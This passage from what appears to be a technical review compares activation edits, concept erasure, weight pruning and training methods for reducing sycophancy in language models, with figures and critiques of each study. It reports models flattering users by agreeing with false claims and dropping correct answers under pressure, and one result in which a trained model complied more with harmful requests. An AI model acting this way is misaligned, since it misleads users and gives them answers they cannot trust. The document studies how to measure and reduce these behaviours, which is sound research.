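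Zhang and colleagues found redundancy among attention heads as well. The best head in the first block predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.767, but switching it off changed the R² of the redshift predictions by less than 0.002. The other 11 heads together still predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.771. Giving the model images with altered extent badly disrupted its predictions, so testing only the best head could have led someone to conclude wrongly that the model doesn't use spatial extent.

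### Reading the prompt again

In a chat model, attention can also copy the user's opinion again from any prompt tokens that the edit left unchanged.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, studied a similar problem in models that simulate people. They told a model that a user liked or disliked risk, and that the user had no preference about color. Changing the user's attitude to risk still changed which color of phone case the model chose. Across five open models, 38–76% of test scenarios still showed a noticeable shift despite this kind of statement of neutrality, even though the models could correctly report that the user had no preference.

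Most of the influence entered while the model was comparing the options, when it attended directly to the description of the user. Blocking that attention cut the unwanted shift by 72–88%, but also weakened the model's response on questions that really were about risk, because both effects used the same route. Erasing a subspace found from answers on a rating scale did not restore neutral behavior when the model had to choose between two options.

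One response is to erase the concept at every token and at every layer in a band, so that each eraser removes what the previous layer recovered. This should work better than a single edit when the information keeps returning in linear form. But the erasers don't remove nonlinear information, and if the band ends before the last layer, a later layer can turn what remains into a linear signal again. The damage to the model also accumulates across layers, as it did when Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B.

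### One concept along many directions

A direction can detect a concept very well without being necessary for detecting it. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, derived a valence direction in Qwen3-4B from nine short stories, each about a different emotion. They had models write 50 paraphrases of each story, averaged the hidden states for each emotion, and took the first principal component of the nine averages. Position along this direction alone predicted whether a movie review was positive, with an AUROC of 0.832.

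A linear probe on the full hidden state reached 0.909. The researchers then projected out the valence direction and retrained the probe, which still reached 0.907. Removing random directions caused a smaller drop, so the valence direction did contain some information about sentiment that the probe couldn't fully replace, though very little.

The valence direction alone predicts sentiment with an AUROC of 0.832. If it and the rest of the hidden state gave independent evidence about sentiment, with normally distributed noise, removing the direction would lower the full hidden state's AUROC from 0.909 to roughly 0.82. The AUROC actually fell only to 0.907, so the rest of the hidden state duplicates nearly all the sentiment information in the valence direction.

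This is consistent with the proof that removing one direction can defeat linear probes for a yes-or-no label. That direction has to be the difference between the two classes' means on the reviews themselves, and the one removed here came from stories about emotions. Deleting Lu and colleagues' judgment axis, which came from value statements, could likewise leave valence just as readable in the claims users make.

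### How much information perfect erasure has to destroy

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* asks how much of a hidden state could survive if no probe of any kind could recover the concept. The 2025 paper measures information in bits. Let X be the original state, A the concept and Z the erased state. H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify X, H(X | A) is the number still needed by someone who knows A, and I(Z; X) is the information that Z gives about X. If Z gives no information about A, then

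I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A).

The eraser computes Z from X, so Z can't contain any information about A that X doesn't. Any information Z contains about X must therefore be information that A doesn't provide.

The minimum loss is H(X) − H(X | A), the information X contains about A. For a yes-or-no concept such as approval, this is never more than one bit, so an editor could in principle erase approval perfectly and keep nearly everything else. Methods such as LEOPARD lose a lot of information because of the kinds of edit they allow and because they must estimate distributions from samples.

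But the limit only restricts how much information an eraser can keep, whatever that information is about. Suppose a hidden state records only whether a claim is true and whether it is liked, and all four combinations are equally common. The state then holds two bits, and an eraser that removes all information about approval can keep at most one. One such eraser could output 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false claim. Another could output 1 for liked truths and disliked falsehoods, and 0 for the rest. Both reach the limit, but the second also removes all information about truth.

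Unequal groups make things harder. Say half of the liked claims are true but only 10% of the disliked ones are. An eraser that always gives the same output for the same input now has to give one output for everything, because no other way of grouping the states is equally common among liked and disliked claims. An eraser that uses chance can do better. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes the limit as out of reach when the groups' distributions differ like this, but in this example three outputs are enough to reach it:

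| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked falsehood | always | never | never |
| Liked truth | never | 4 times in 5 | 1 time in 5 |
| Disliked falsehood | 5 times in 9 | 4 times in 9 | never |
| Disliked truth | never | never | always |

The three outputs have the same probabilities in each group (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1), so they carry no information about approval. They also keep the maximum of 0.73 bits. But four in nine disliked falsehoods get the same output as most liked truths. This is another form of the earlier conflict between global and conditional erasure.

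The paper also assumes a finite set of possible states, each belonging to only one group. Its method must estimate how common the states are, which is difficult for vectors with thousands of coordinates. The limit allows an eraser to relabel the states in any way. A new probe could learn the new labels, but the model's existing layers would misread them.

### Why a failed probe doesn't prove that a concept is gone

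A probe can fail because the concept is absent, because the probe is too simple, or because its training went wrong, as seems to have happened with Mistral-7B. A probe on the final token also cannot detect the user's opinion in earlier tokens, and a probe on an average over tokens can miss differences between them.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard a concept is for a probe to learn. In the test on biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger found that probes identified gender with 58.8% accuracy both after FaRM, an older nonlinear method, and after a version of LEOPARD that kept 10 dimensions and didn't apply LEACE first. They also measured description length, the amount of data needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which is higher when the concept is harder to learn. It was 237 kilobits after FaRM and 193 after this version of LEOPARD, so by this measure gender was easier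 to recover after LEOPARD.

Anyone claiming that an edit has removed information about approval should therefore train several kinds of probe, repeat the training, and check that the same procedure can detect a weak planted signal. It also helps to run the edited states through the next few layers and probe again, since those layers may expose information that the first probes missed. Even if none of these probes finds a signal, the editor still has to change the user's opinion in the prompt and see whether the answer changes, because the model may use a signal that the probes can't detect.

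## Side effects on true agreement, updating and other judgments

If a test includes only users' mistaken beliefs, an edit that simply makes the model disagree more will score well, even if it also makes the model worse at agreeing with true statements and learning from corrections. Researchers have found both problems in real models.

### Testing both sides of each topic

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* describes a test for this problem that uses 50 statements, in pairs that take opposite sides of 25 topics. Twelve are about hard facts ("The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round"), and twelve are about common misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. The other 26 are opinions, such as whether tea is better than coffee. Each prompt told Llama-3-8B-Instruct that it was a friend having a casual conversation, presented one statement as the user's view,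 and asked whether the model agreed. The model answered each prompt 20 times with random sampling.

Asking about both sides of a topic helps separate sycophancy from a stable opinion. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so it seems to have a real preference. On tea and coffee, it agreed with one side 100% of the time and with the other 95%. On the seven topics where it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, its average agreement was 93%.

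The edit added αv to the hidden state at layer 8. The vector v = μ_disagree − μ_agree is the mean hidden state for statements the model rejected minus the mean for statements it accepted, both taken at the last token before the answer. The main test used α = 2. At α = 4, many answers were unusable.

Steering reduced agreement on the seven sycophantic topics by 89%. It also reduced agreement with correct hard facts, by 20% across all six hard-fact topics and by 14% in a comparison of statements with similar starting rates (93.2% for the sycophantic topics and 95.7% for the facts). The 95.7% is exactly the average for five of the six facts, so this comparison seems to leave out the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time. The model agreed with that statement only 55% of the time before steering.

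A test using only the false hard facts would have missed the damage, because the model accepted them less than 6% of the time before and after steering.

The 89% result on opinions is also less clearly an improvement than it seems, because a model that rejects both "Tea is better than coffee" and "Coffee is better than tea" isn't obviously more honest than one that accepts both.

The paper argues that steering did more than push every answer equally toward "no", because the two groups started at similar rates but fell by very different amounts. However, 20 answers are too few to distinguish a statement that the model accepts 97% of the time from one that it accepts 99.99% of the time. On the sycophantic topics, agreement fell from 93% to about 9%, or about 4.9 in log-odds. The same push would take the 97% statement to 19%, but the 99.99% statement only to about 99%. A uniform push could therefore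 explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because two of the five facts started at 83% and 95%. A push of that size would have nearly eliminated agreement with those two and lowered the average across all five by at least a third.

The damage also depended on the prompt, and it was greater where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove. With neutral wording and no mention of a friend, the unsteered model agreed with only 5% of the statements from three of the sycophantic topics, but steering at half strength reduced its agreement with three correct facts from 100% to 70%. With the friend prompt, the same steering reduced it only to 97%. Testing only prompts that bring out sycophancy could therefore miss most of the harm.

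### Whether the two kinds of agreement are distinct

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* also examines whether the model represents sycophantic and factual agreement differently. It compares 149 hidden states from cases where the model agreed on a sycophantic topic with 54 from cases where the model agreed with a correct hard fact. The ten directions along which each group's states varied most defined a subspace for that group. The similarity between the two subspaces was 0.15 on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), while random splits of the same states averaged 0.32.

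The two subspaces contained similar shares of the steering direction's squared length, 31% and 33%. The paper concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement distinctly, but that steering along this direction can't target one without the other.

The evidence that they are distinct is weaker than it looks. The groups also differ in topic, with one covering subjects like pets and drinks and the other subjects like vaccines and the Moon landing. In addition, the 203 hidden states come from only about 20 different prompts, and states recorded before the model starts its answer should be identical each time a prompt is repeated. A random split therefore puts copies of the same state in both resulting groups, which makes the groups more similar regardless of how the model represents agreement. Splitting the states by topic would be a fairer comparison.

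The damage to true agreement is easier to explain, because the statements the model rejected included false hard facts and the ones it accepted included true ones. The steering direction therefore runs partly from true to false, much like the "sycophancy direction" that Pandey removed.

These results come from one small model, compressed to 4-bit precision, and one kind of direction. In Mistral-7B, the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little to usefully test side effects. Edits to individual attention heads, or erasers fitted separately to true and false claims, might be more selective.

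### Weights shared with ordinary updating

A useful model also has to change its answer when it gets good information. In October 2026, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad reported that sycophancy and this kind of updating depend partly on the same weights. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and chose which weights to remove as follows:

1. Collect 512 examples in which the model gave in to a user's unsupported opinion. For each weight w, estimate how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on those sycophantic answers, using the average of −w · ∂ℓ/∂w.
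2. Estimate how much removing each weight would disturb ordinary answers to factual questions and instructions, and protect the most important weights.
3. Set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. This is about one weight in ten million.

None of the examples contained a claim from a reliable source. On new questions, Llama gave in to users 38% of the time after pruning, down from 57%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices had no effect.

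The researchers then measured how far a claim moved the model's log-odds toward the claimed answer. They paired wrong claims with questions the model had answered correctly, and right claims with questions it had answered incorrectly.

| Claim | Llama, before and after pruning | Change | Qwen, before and after pruning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | −35% | 16.37 → 9.42 | −42% |
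| User gives the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | −50% | 19.06 → 13.29 | −30% |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | −40% | 24.97 → 15.91 | −36% |
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | −53% | 24.86 → 18.72 | −25% |

In Llama, pruning weakened the effect of right answers more than wrong ones, which is the opposite of what an editor wants. Pruning worked better in Qwen, but still removed a quarter of its response to correct information from reliable sources. Whether the claim came from the user or a reliable source made little difference in either model.

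Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. In Llama, 39% of the weights chosen this way were also in the sycophancy set, and in Qwen 30% were. For comparison, repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave an overlap of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while selecting weights for plain factual recall gave about 1%. (The recall questions were open-ended and the others were multiple choice, so the answer format could account for some of the difference.)

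The overlap is therefore substantial but far from complete. An obvious next step is to prune only the weights unique to the sycophancy set. This might harm updating less, although a weight just outside the top 1,000 for updating could still matter to it.

### Whether an edit can keep one and remove the other

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) looked for the same trade-off with steering. They compared cases where a model dropped a right answer because the user disagreed and cases where it corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note. For each behavior, they averaged the changes that the follow-up message caused in the hidden state to get a direction. Across four models and four datasets, the average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84.

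Some of this similarity probably comes from having a follow-up message at all, regardless of its content. Aamir and Bin Adil compared prompts with and without pushback and found that the directions for their four kinds of pushback had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.64 to 0.88. They attribute much of this overlap to the length and format of the prompt. An irrelevant follow-up message would have been a useful control for Ma and colleagues.

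Ma and colleagues also ranked the neurons in the feed-forward layers by their estimated effect on sycophancy and on updating. Between 38% and 90% of the top 50 neurons were the same for both. But neurons that help the model choose between any two answers would also rank highly for both behaviors. The pruning results are better evidence of a shared mechanism, because weights chosen only for their effect on sycophancy also mattered for updating.

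Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviors by subtracting from each steering direction its component along the other, then steering with the remainder. They counted a setting as selective if the model abandoned no more right answers than before and corrected more wrong ones. The increase in corrections had to occur both when the reference note had no named source and when the user presented its content as their own view. Ten of 36 settings passed, compared with five for the original directions.

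The improvement is small, and some of it could be chance. The test set had only 120 questions, and a single question could decide whether a setting passed. With the best setting, Llama-3.1-8B kept about five more right answers. It also made about three more corrections when the evidence came from unattributed notes, but only one more when the user presented it. With the only setting that passed for Qwen3-8B, the model kept no additional right answers and made about one more correction with each source of evidence.

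Vennemeyer and colleagues provide more hopeful evidence. Their direction for sycophantic agreement still had a selective effect after they projected out the directions for genuine agreement and praise. They also tested Qwen3-30B in longer conversations where the user keeps pressing a false assumption. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model stop challenging the user 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering along the genuine-agreement direction. However, the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed sides, adding 0.14 and 0.10 changes per conversation, respectively.

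These findings are compatible with the trade-off with updating. Most of Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments used questions that the model could answer correctly without help, so its hidden states could contain information that the user was wrong, and an edit could use it. But when the model is mistaken, a user's correct objection contradicts its belief, just as a false objection contradicts a correct belief. A truth direction can't reliably distinguish the two kinds of objection, because it reflects what the model has learned, including its mistakes.

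The support given for a claim, such as a reference note or a good argument, can at least sometimes distinguish updating on evidence from approval-seeking agreement. One way to look for an edit that preserves updating is therefore to compare prompts of similar length that make the same claim with and without evidence.

In the head-steering experiment by Genadi and colleagues, Llama abandoned half as many right answers as it did without steering, and still corrected almost as many wrong ones. This is encouraging, but the user expressed doubt without giving any evidence. The corrections therefore show that the model could still reconsider, but don't show whether it would respond properly to new information.

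### What capability benchmarks miss

An edit can damage updating without lowering scores much on standard capability tests. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad ran their pruned models on 12 benchmarks covering reading, factual knowledge, coding and similar skills, and no score fell by more than four percentage points. Llama's MMLU score rose from 57.0% to 57.7%. The models could still work out the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt. Such tests don't detect the damage to updating because they never give the model a claim that conflicts with its own answer.

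Capability tests are still necessary because they can reveal damage that a sycophancy test misses. For comparison, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tested the steering edit described earlier. In Llama, it reduced how often the model gave in to users only from 57% to 55%, but it lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia test, from 62% to 22%. The steered model also reversed 66% of its moral judgments under user pressure, up from 33% before the edit. The researchers had tuned the edit on factual questions, and any resistance it gave did not carry over to moral ones. The damage was much smaller in Qwen.

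Edits can also change a model's general outlook. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) found that removing a refusal direction made models more optimistic, shifted their stated confidence and reduced their use of words expressing uncertainty. The models largely kept their ability to follow instructions.

### Controls for side effects

An editor should run the following tests on both the original and the edited model, with the random edits as a further comparison.

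| Control | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct users | A user says that the Earth is round | The edit makes the model disagree more in general |
| Disliked truths | A user doubts that the Earth is round, or asks about a disease that is usually fatal | The model still avoids unwelcome facts |
| Disliked falsehoods | A user rightly rejects a grim but mistaken claim | The edit has reversed the bias |
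| Good evidence | A reference note shows that the model's first answer was wrong | The edit makes the model stubborn |
| Neutral prompts | A factual question with no opinion or persona | The edit does harm where there is no sycophancy |
| Judgments about value | A user asks whether an action was cruel | The edit removes information that the answer needs |
| Random edits | Random vectors of the same strength, or random weights of similar size | Any disturbance would have the same effect |

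Comparisons with random edits matter because almost any disturbance makes some models less sycophantic. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models toward roles such as a skeptic and a judge, and compared the results with those of ten random vectors of the same strength. In Gemma 2 27B, the random vectors reduced the log-odds of agreeing with the user by only 0.15 on average, while the role vectors had much larger effects. In Qwen 3 32B, the random vectors reduced the log-odds by 0.76 on average, and their effects varied so much that those of the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. Part of the apparent benefit in Qwen may therefore have nothing to do with the roles. With this much variation, comparing against only one random vector could easily mislead.

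Tests in which the user is right need enough questions and a score that measures agreement. Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false claims, and it stated the correct fact in all 16 cases when steered toward the skeptic or the judge. This is encouraging, but eight successes on eight true claims are compatible with a failure rate of about 30%. The grader, another AI model, checked only whether the reply contained the correct fact, so a reply that began by disagreeing with a true claim and then repeated it as a correction would have passed.

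Scoring should also separate wrong answers from missing ones. Aamir and Bin Adil found that under pushback, Llama-3.2-1B dropped a correct answer without giving another in 8.2% of conversations, compared with 1.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. An edit that made a model noncommittal would reduce wrong answers without making the model more likely to keep correct ones under pushback.

Tests of disliked truths should include both facts that the user denies and facts that are unpleasant in themselves, because an edit aimed at one approval signal may not affect the other. They should also include matching falsehoods, because erasing approval with unbalanced data can make a model too likely to judge bad news true.

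Some answers should depend on whether something is good or bad. A model must represent injury as bad to explain why a medicine's side effects matter, and it must distinguish kindness from cruelty to give moral advice. In the experiment on price and grammar ratings, reversing the moral direction improved those ratings but made the model's moral ratings less like people's. Some answers should also depend on the user's preferences. If someone who dislikes coffee asks what to order, an edit that makes the model ignore that preference has removed too much.

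## How editing compares with training

Training and editing can both aim to make truthfulness invariant to approval. Training can adjust any part of the network, whereas an edit changes the hidden states in one fixed way and leaves the later layers unchanged. However, training is only as selective as its objective, and a model can satisfy many objectives by ignoring the user altogether.

### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

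Mohsin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by rewarding pressure independence and evidence responsiveness separately. They built 800 groups of prompts about mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. One group is about whether governments should adopt a universal basic income, and includes one passage of evidence in favor and one against. The model first answers with each passage and no pressure, and the researchers keep the group only if the two answers contradict each other. They then combine each passage with a user who favors a basic income and is a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate, which makes six prompts.

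Training has two phases. In the first, the model practices giving the pressure-free answers to both passages. In the second, it writes four answers to each pressured prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Let y be the new answer, b the pressure-free answer to the same evidence, and o the user's opinion. A separate model estimates the probability that one text implies or contradicts another, and the reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

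| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − contradicts(b, y) | Stops pressure from moving the answer |
| Context fidelity | implies(b, y) | Ties the answer to the evidence |
| Position consistency | implies(b, y) − contradicts(b, y), only if the evidence opposes the user | Stops vague answers from scoring well |
| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | implies(o, y), plus 1 for hedging | Discourages automatic agreement |
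| Factual correctness | implies(b, y), only in mathematics and physics | Anchors factual answers |

The factual term has the same formula as the context fidelity term, so adding it only gives context fidelity more weight. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so it discourages correct agreement, although other terms reward it.

In ablations on Llama-3.1-8B, removing a term mostly worsened the measure that matched it. Removing pressure resistance raised the score for shifting under pressure from 0.03 to 0.15, and removing the agreement penalty raised the agreement score from 0 to 0.29. Skipping the first phase made all four measures worse.

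These measures have problems, however. The pressure score compares answers under weak and strong pressure, so a model that always gives in can score perfectly. The paper also defines its measure of following evidence in two incompatible ways. Higher scores on this measure are supposed to be better, but artificial answers that always repeated the user's opinion scored 0.75, while those that always followed the evidence scored 0.001.

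SycophancyEval, an outside benchmark, gives better evidence. It includes questions where the prompt suggests a wrong answer, a form of pressure absent from the training data. The rate of sycophantic answers fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested (two Llama models, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%. The training did transfer, but the trained models still gave sycophantic answers 53–64% of the time. On this benchmark, Mohsin and colleagues compared the trained models only with the untrained ones, so the result doesn't show that five separate reward terms work better than one combined reward.

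### Training a model to match its own answers

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a user's guess. The original method, from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), matches outputs. The model answers a prompt without the cue, and training then teaches it to give the same answer when the cue is added. No one has to label the correct answers.

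Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a version that matches hidden states. It minimizes the average over layers l and tokens t of

‖h(t, l, cued prompt) − h₀(t, l, clean prompt)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the tokens after the cue, where the two prompts are identical. The table shows how often each model avoided picking a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

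| Model | Original | Matching outputs | Matching hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The two methods did about equally well, and accuracy on the ordinary MMLU questions changed by at most 2.5 points. Using the model's own answers as targets matters. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers written by the older GPT-3.5, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

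The methods produce similar results in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs pushed the hidden states for clean and cued prompts further apart, and training on hidden states barely lowered the loss on outputs.

### Right suggestions lose influence too

All the users in that test were wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct suggestions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with both methods and two others, one that matches attention patterns and one that rewards the model for choosing the suggested option equally often with and without the cue.

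Correct suggestions usually lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones. The ratio was 3.6 for output matching in Llama, where the method barely reduced the influence of wrong suggestions. Gupta and colleagues count the lost influence of correct suggestions as a failure, because a good fix should keep the model following them.

That standard seems too strict. The cue was a bare opinion and was right on only 239 of the 1,213 training questions, so ignoring it was the correct lesson to draw from those data. When the model can't answer a question alone, it also can't recognize a right suggestion unless it knows something about the source. A fairer test would vary the source's reliability, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad did when they tested edits.

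Gupta and colleagues tried shifting the target answers toward the user's suggestion and, separately, using the correct labels. Neither change helped much, and both mostly weakened the whole effect. They also describe a method that uses reinforcement learning with cues that are right half the time, and rewards correct answers whether the cue is right or wrong. Models trained this way still did well when the cue was right.

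The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, every suggestion came before the question. When the suggestion came at the end of the prompt, matching hidden states removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Varying the position during training extended the effect to other positions, though in Llama it halved the benefit for suggestions that came first.

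Training also did not remove the mechanism by which a suggestion influences the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset a few attention heads to the values they have without the suggestion, which corrected 60–91% of the errors that remained after training. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. So training seems to reduce the suggestion's influence, much as an edit might.

Consistency training can also make sycophancy worse, because it copies whatever the model does on clean prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on mathematics problems in which the user was always right. Matching hidden states then raised the sycophancy rate by 18.8 points on average, and matching outputs raised it by 10.0. In Llama models that had already received ordinary chat training, the consistency methods tested had an average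 effect close to zero.

### Unlearning sycophantic answers

Unlearning makes unwanted answers less likely without specifying better ones. Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, told each model to be sycophantic and collected its answers to 400 prompts. They then removed the instruction and trained the model to avoid those answers. They gave the first 15 tokens less weight, because otherwise a model could satisfy the objective by dropping an opening like "You are absolutely right!"

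The share of answers that matched the user's view fell by an average of 41 points across three subjects in Llama-3-8B and 13 points in Qwen2.5-7B. On philosophy questions, which were absent from training, it fell by 52 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen. Both models mostly kept their general ability. The largest drop on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions was 2.4 points, for Llama on following instructions.

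The questions have no correct answers, though, so they don't test truthfulness. Llama ended close to the rate expected from random guessing, which could mean that it ignored the user's opinion or that it had stopped answering sensibly.

### Data, cost and reversibility

Editing doesn't always need less data than training. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) describes a steering vector made from 100 questions, each with a sycophantic and a truthful answer. Kelkar and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had made for role-playing, which need no sycophancy data. But an eraser that preserves information about truth needs a large, balanced sample of claims with known truth values. Unlearning used 400 prompts and consistency training used about 1,200 questions, and neither required correct answers.

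Editing usually takes less compute than training. Fitting a vector or an eraser only requires running the model on the examples, while training also requires calculating weight updates. Some training methods also need many sampled answers. The method that matches how often the model picks the suggested option uses up to 256 per question.

A developer can easily undo an edit or change its strength from one prompt to the next. Training can be nearly as reversible if it uses adapters, as Gupta and colleagues did. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that a developer can switch off. Merging them permanently into the model is less predictable, and it changed the results of 48 of the 51 models Gupta and colleagues trained by more than a tolerance they had set in advance.

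The effects of training can also fade when a developer trains the model further. After 125 training steps on harmless instructions, the Gemma models lost 19–45% of their improvement. But the original model also became more sycophantic, and once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that increase, the remaining loss was within the noise. An edit might not last any better, because further training can move the directions it relies on.

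### Guarantees and new kinds of pressure

LEACE's guarantee covers linear probes, not a model's answers. Consistency training comes closer to the goal because it works on answers or on all the hidden states after the cue, but it has no guarantee beyond the training prompts. Its effects can also be narrow, as the results for moved cues show.

Training has a somewhat better record than editing on new kinds of pressure. Matching outputs for one bias reduced eight others in the 2024 work, but it barely affected five unfamiliar kinds of cue in Gupta and colleagues' Llama model. The benefits of reward decomposition carried over to suggested answers, but not to questions where the model should have challenged the user's premise or moral view. Under emotional pressure on matters of opinion, the trained Llama model did very slightly worse than the original.

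Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that training a model against one problem can reduce or worsen another. Training Gemma-3-27B to resist requests designed to get around its safety rules cut its sycophancy score from 1.00 to 0.42. Training it to stay calm after repeated rejection had little effect on sycophancy but raised how often it complied with harmful requests from 49% to 87%.

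Edits have also transferred unevenly. Steering tuned on factual questions made Llama reverse more of its moral judgments. In *Beacon* (2025), steering reduced openly emotional agreement, but hedged agreement and agreement on ideological topics remained. That result is based on very few errors, 15 before steering and 11 after.

### Direct comparisons

In the closest comparison, Irpan and colleagues replaced hidden states in Gemma 2 2B with those from the same prompt without the cue. This raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy from 49% to 86% when done at every layer, and to 65% when done at one layer. Training the model to match hidden states reached 64%, well short of what a perfect correction could achieve. But replacing hidden states this way requires the clean prompt, and anyone who has that can ask the model to answer it directly, so a practical edit has to estimate the correction from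 other prompts.

Gautam and colleagues copied one middle-layer hidden state from a trained Gemma-3-4B into the untrained model. On prompts where only the trained model resisted the user's suggestion, this recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. Much of the benefit of training therefore passes through a hidden state that an edit could change. But the copied state differed for each prompt, so the result doesn't show that one fixed vector would work as well.

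Ling and colleagues compared unlearning with steering, but only on creativity. None of these studies uses the same model and the same test of sycophancy to compare a practical edit with training.

Comparing numbers across studies is a poor substitute, because the choice of vector and test can matter more than the choice between editing and training. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), steering lowered sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B from 76.5% to 24.3% in one setting. The steering edit by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad lowered it by only two points in a Llama model of the same version and size. These results differ by far more than the effects of the training methods in Irpan and colleagues' experiments.

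### When to edit and when to train

Editing makes most sense when a developer wants a quick, reversible correction for a specific signal, or wants to find out how the model uses that signal. An edit is also easier to inspect than the changes made by training, because a researcher can compare the edited direction with a truth direction before applying the edit, and can see exactly how much of each hidden state the edit removes. These checks might help avoid the loss of true agreement reported in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*.

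Training is more promising than editing when the model has to decide how much weight to give a user's opinion. The right weight depends on the question, the evidence and the source, so subtracting the same direction every time is unlikely to produce it. Training can change how later layers use the information, provided the examples include correct users and reliable sources. The reward decomposition and the method that uses right and wrong cues equally often move toward this kind of training, whereas standard consistency training mostly teaches the model to discount the cue.

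A developer could also train a model first and then edit the attention heads through which suggestions still affect its answers. Gupta and colleagues' patching results suggest that this could correct many of the remaining errors, but the developer would need a way to estimate each head's normal output when no clean prompt is available.
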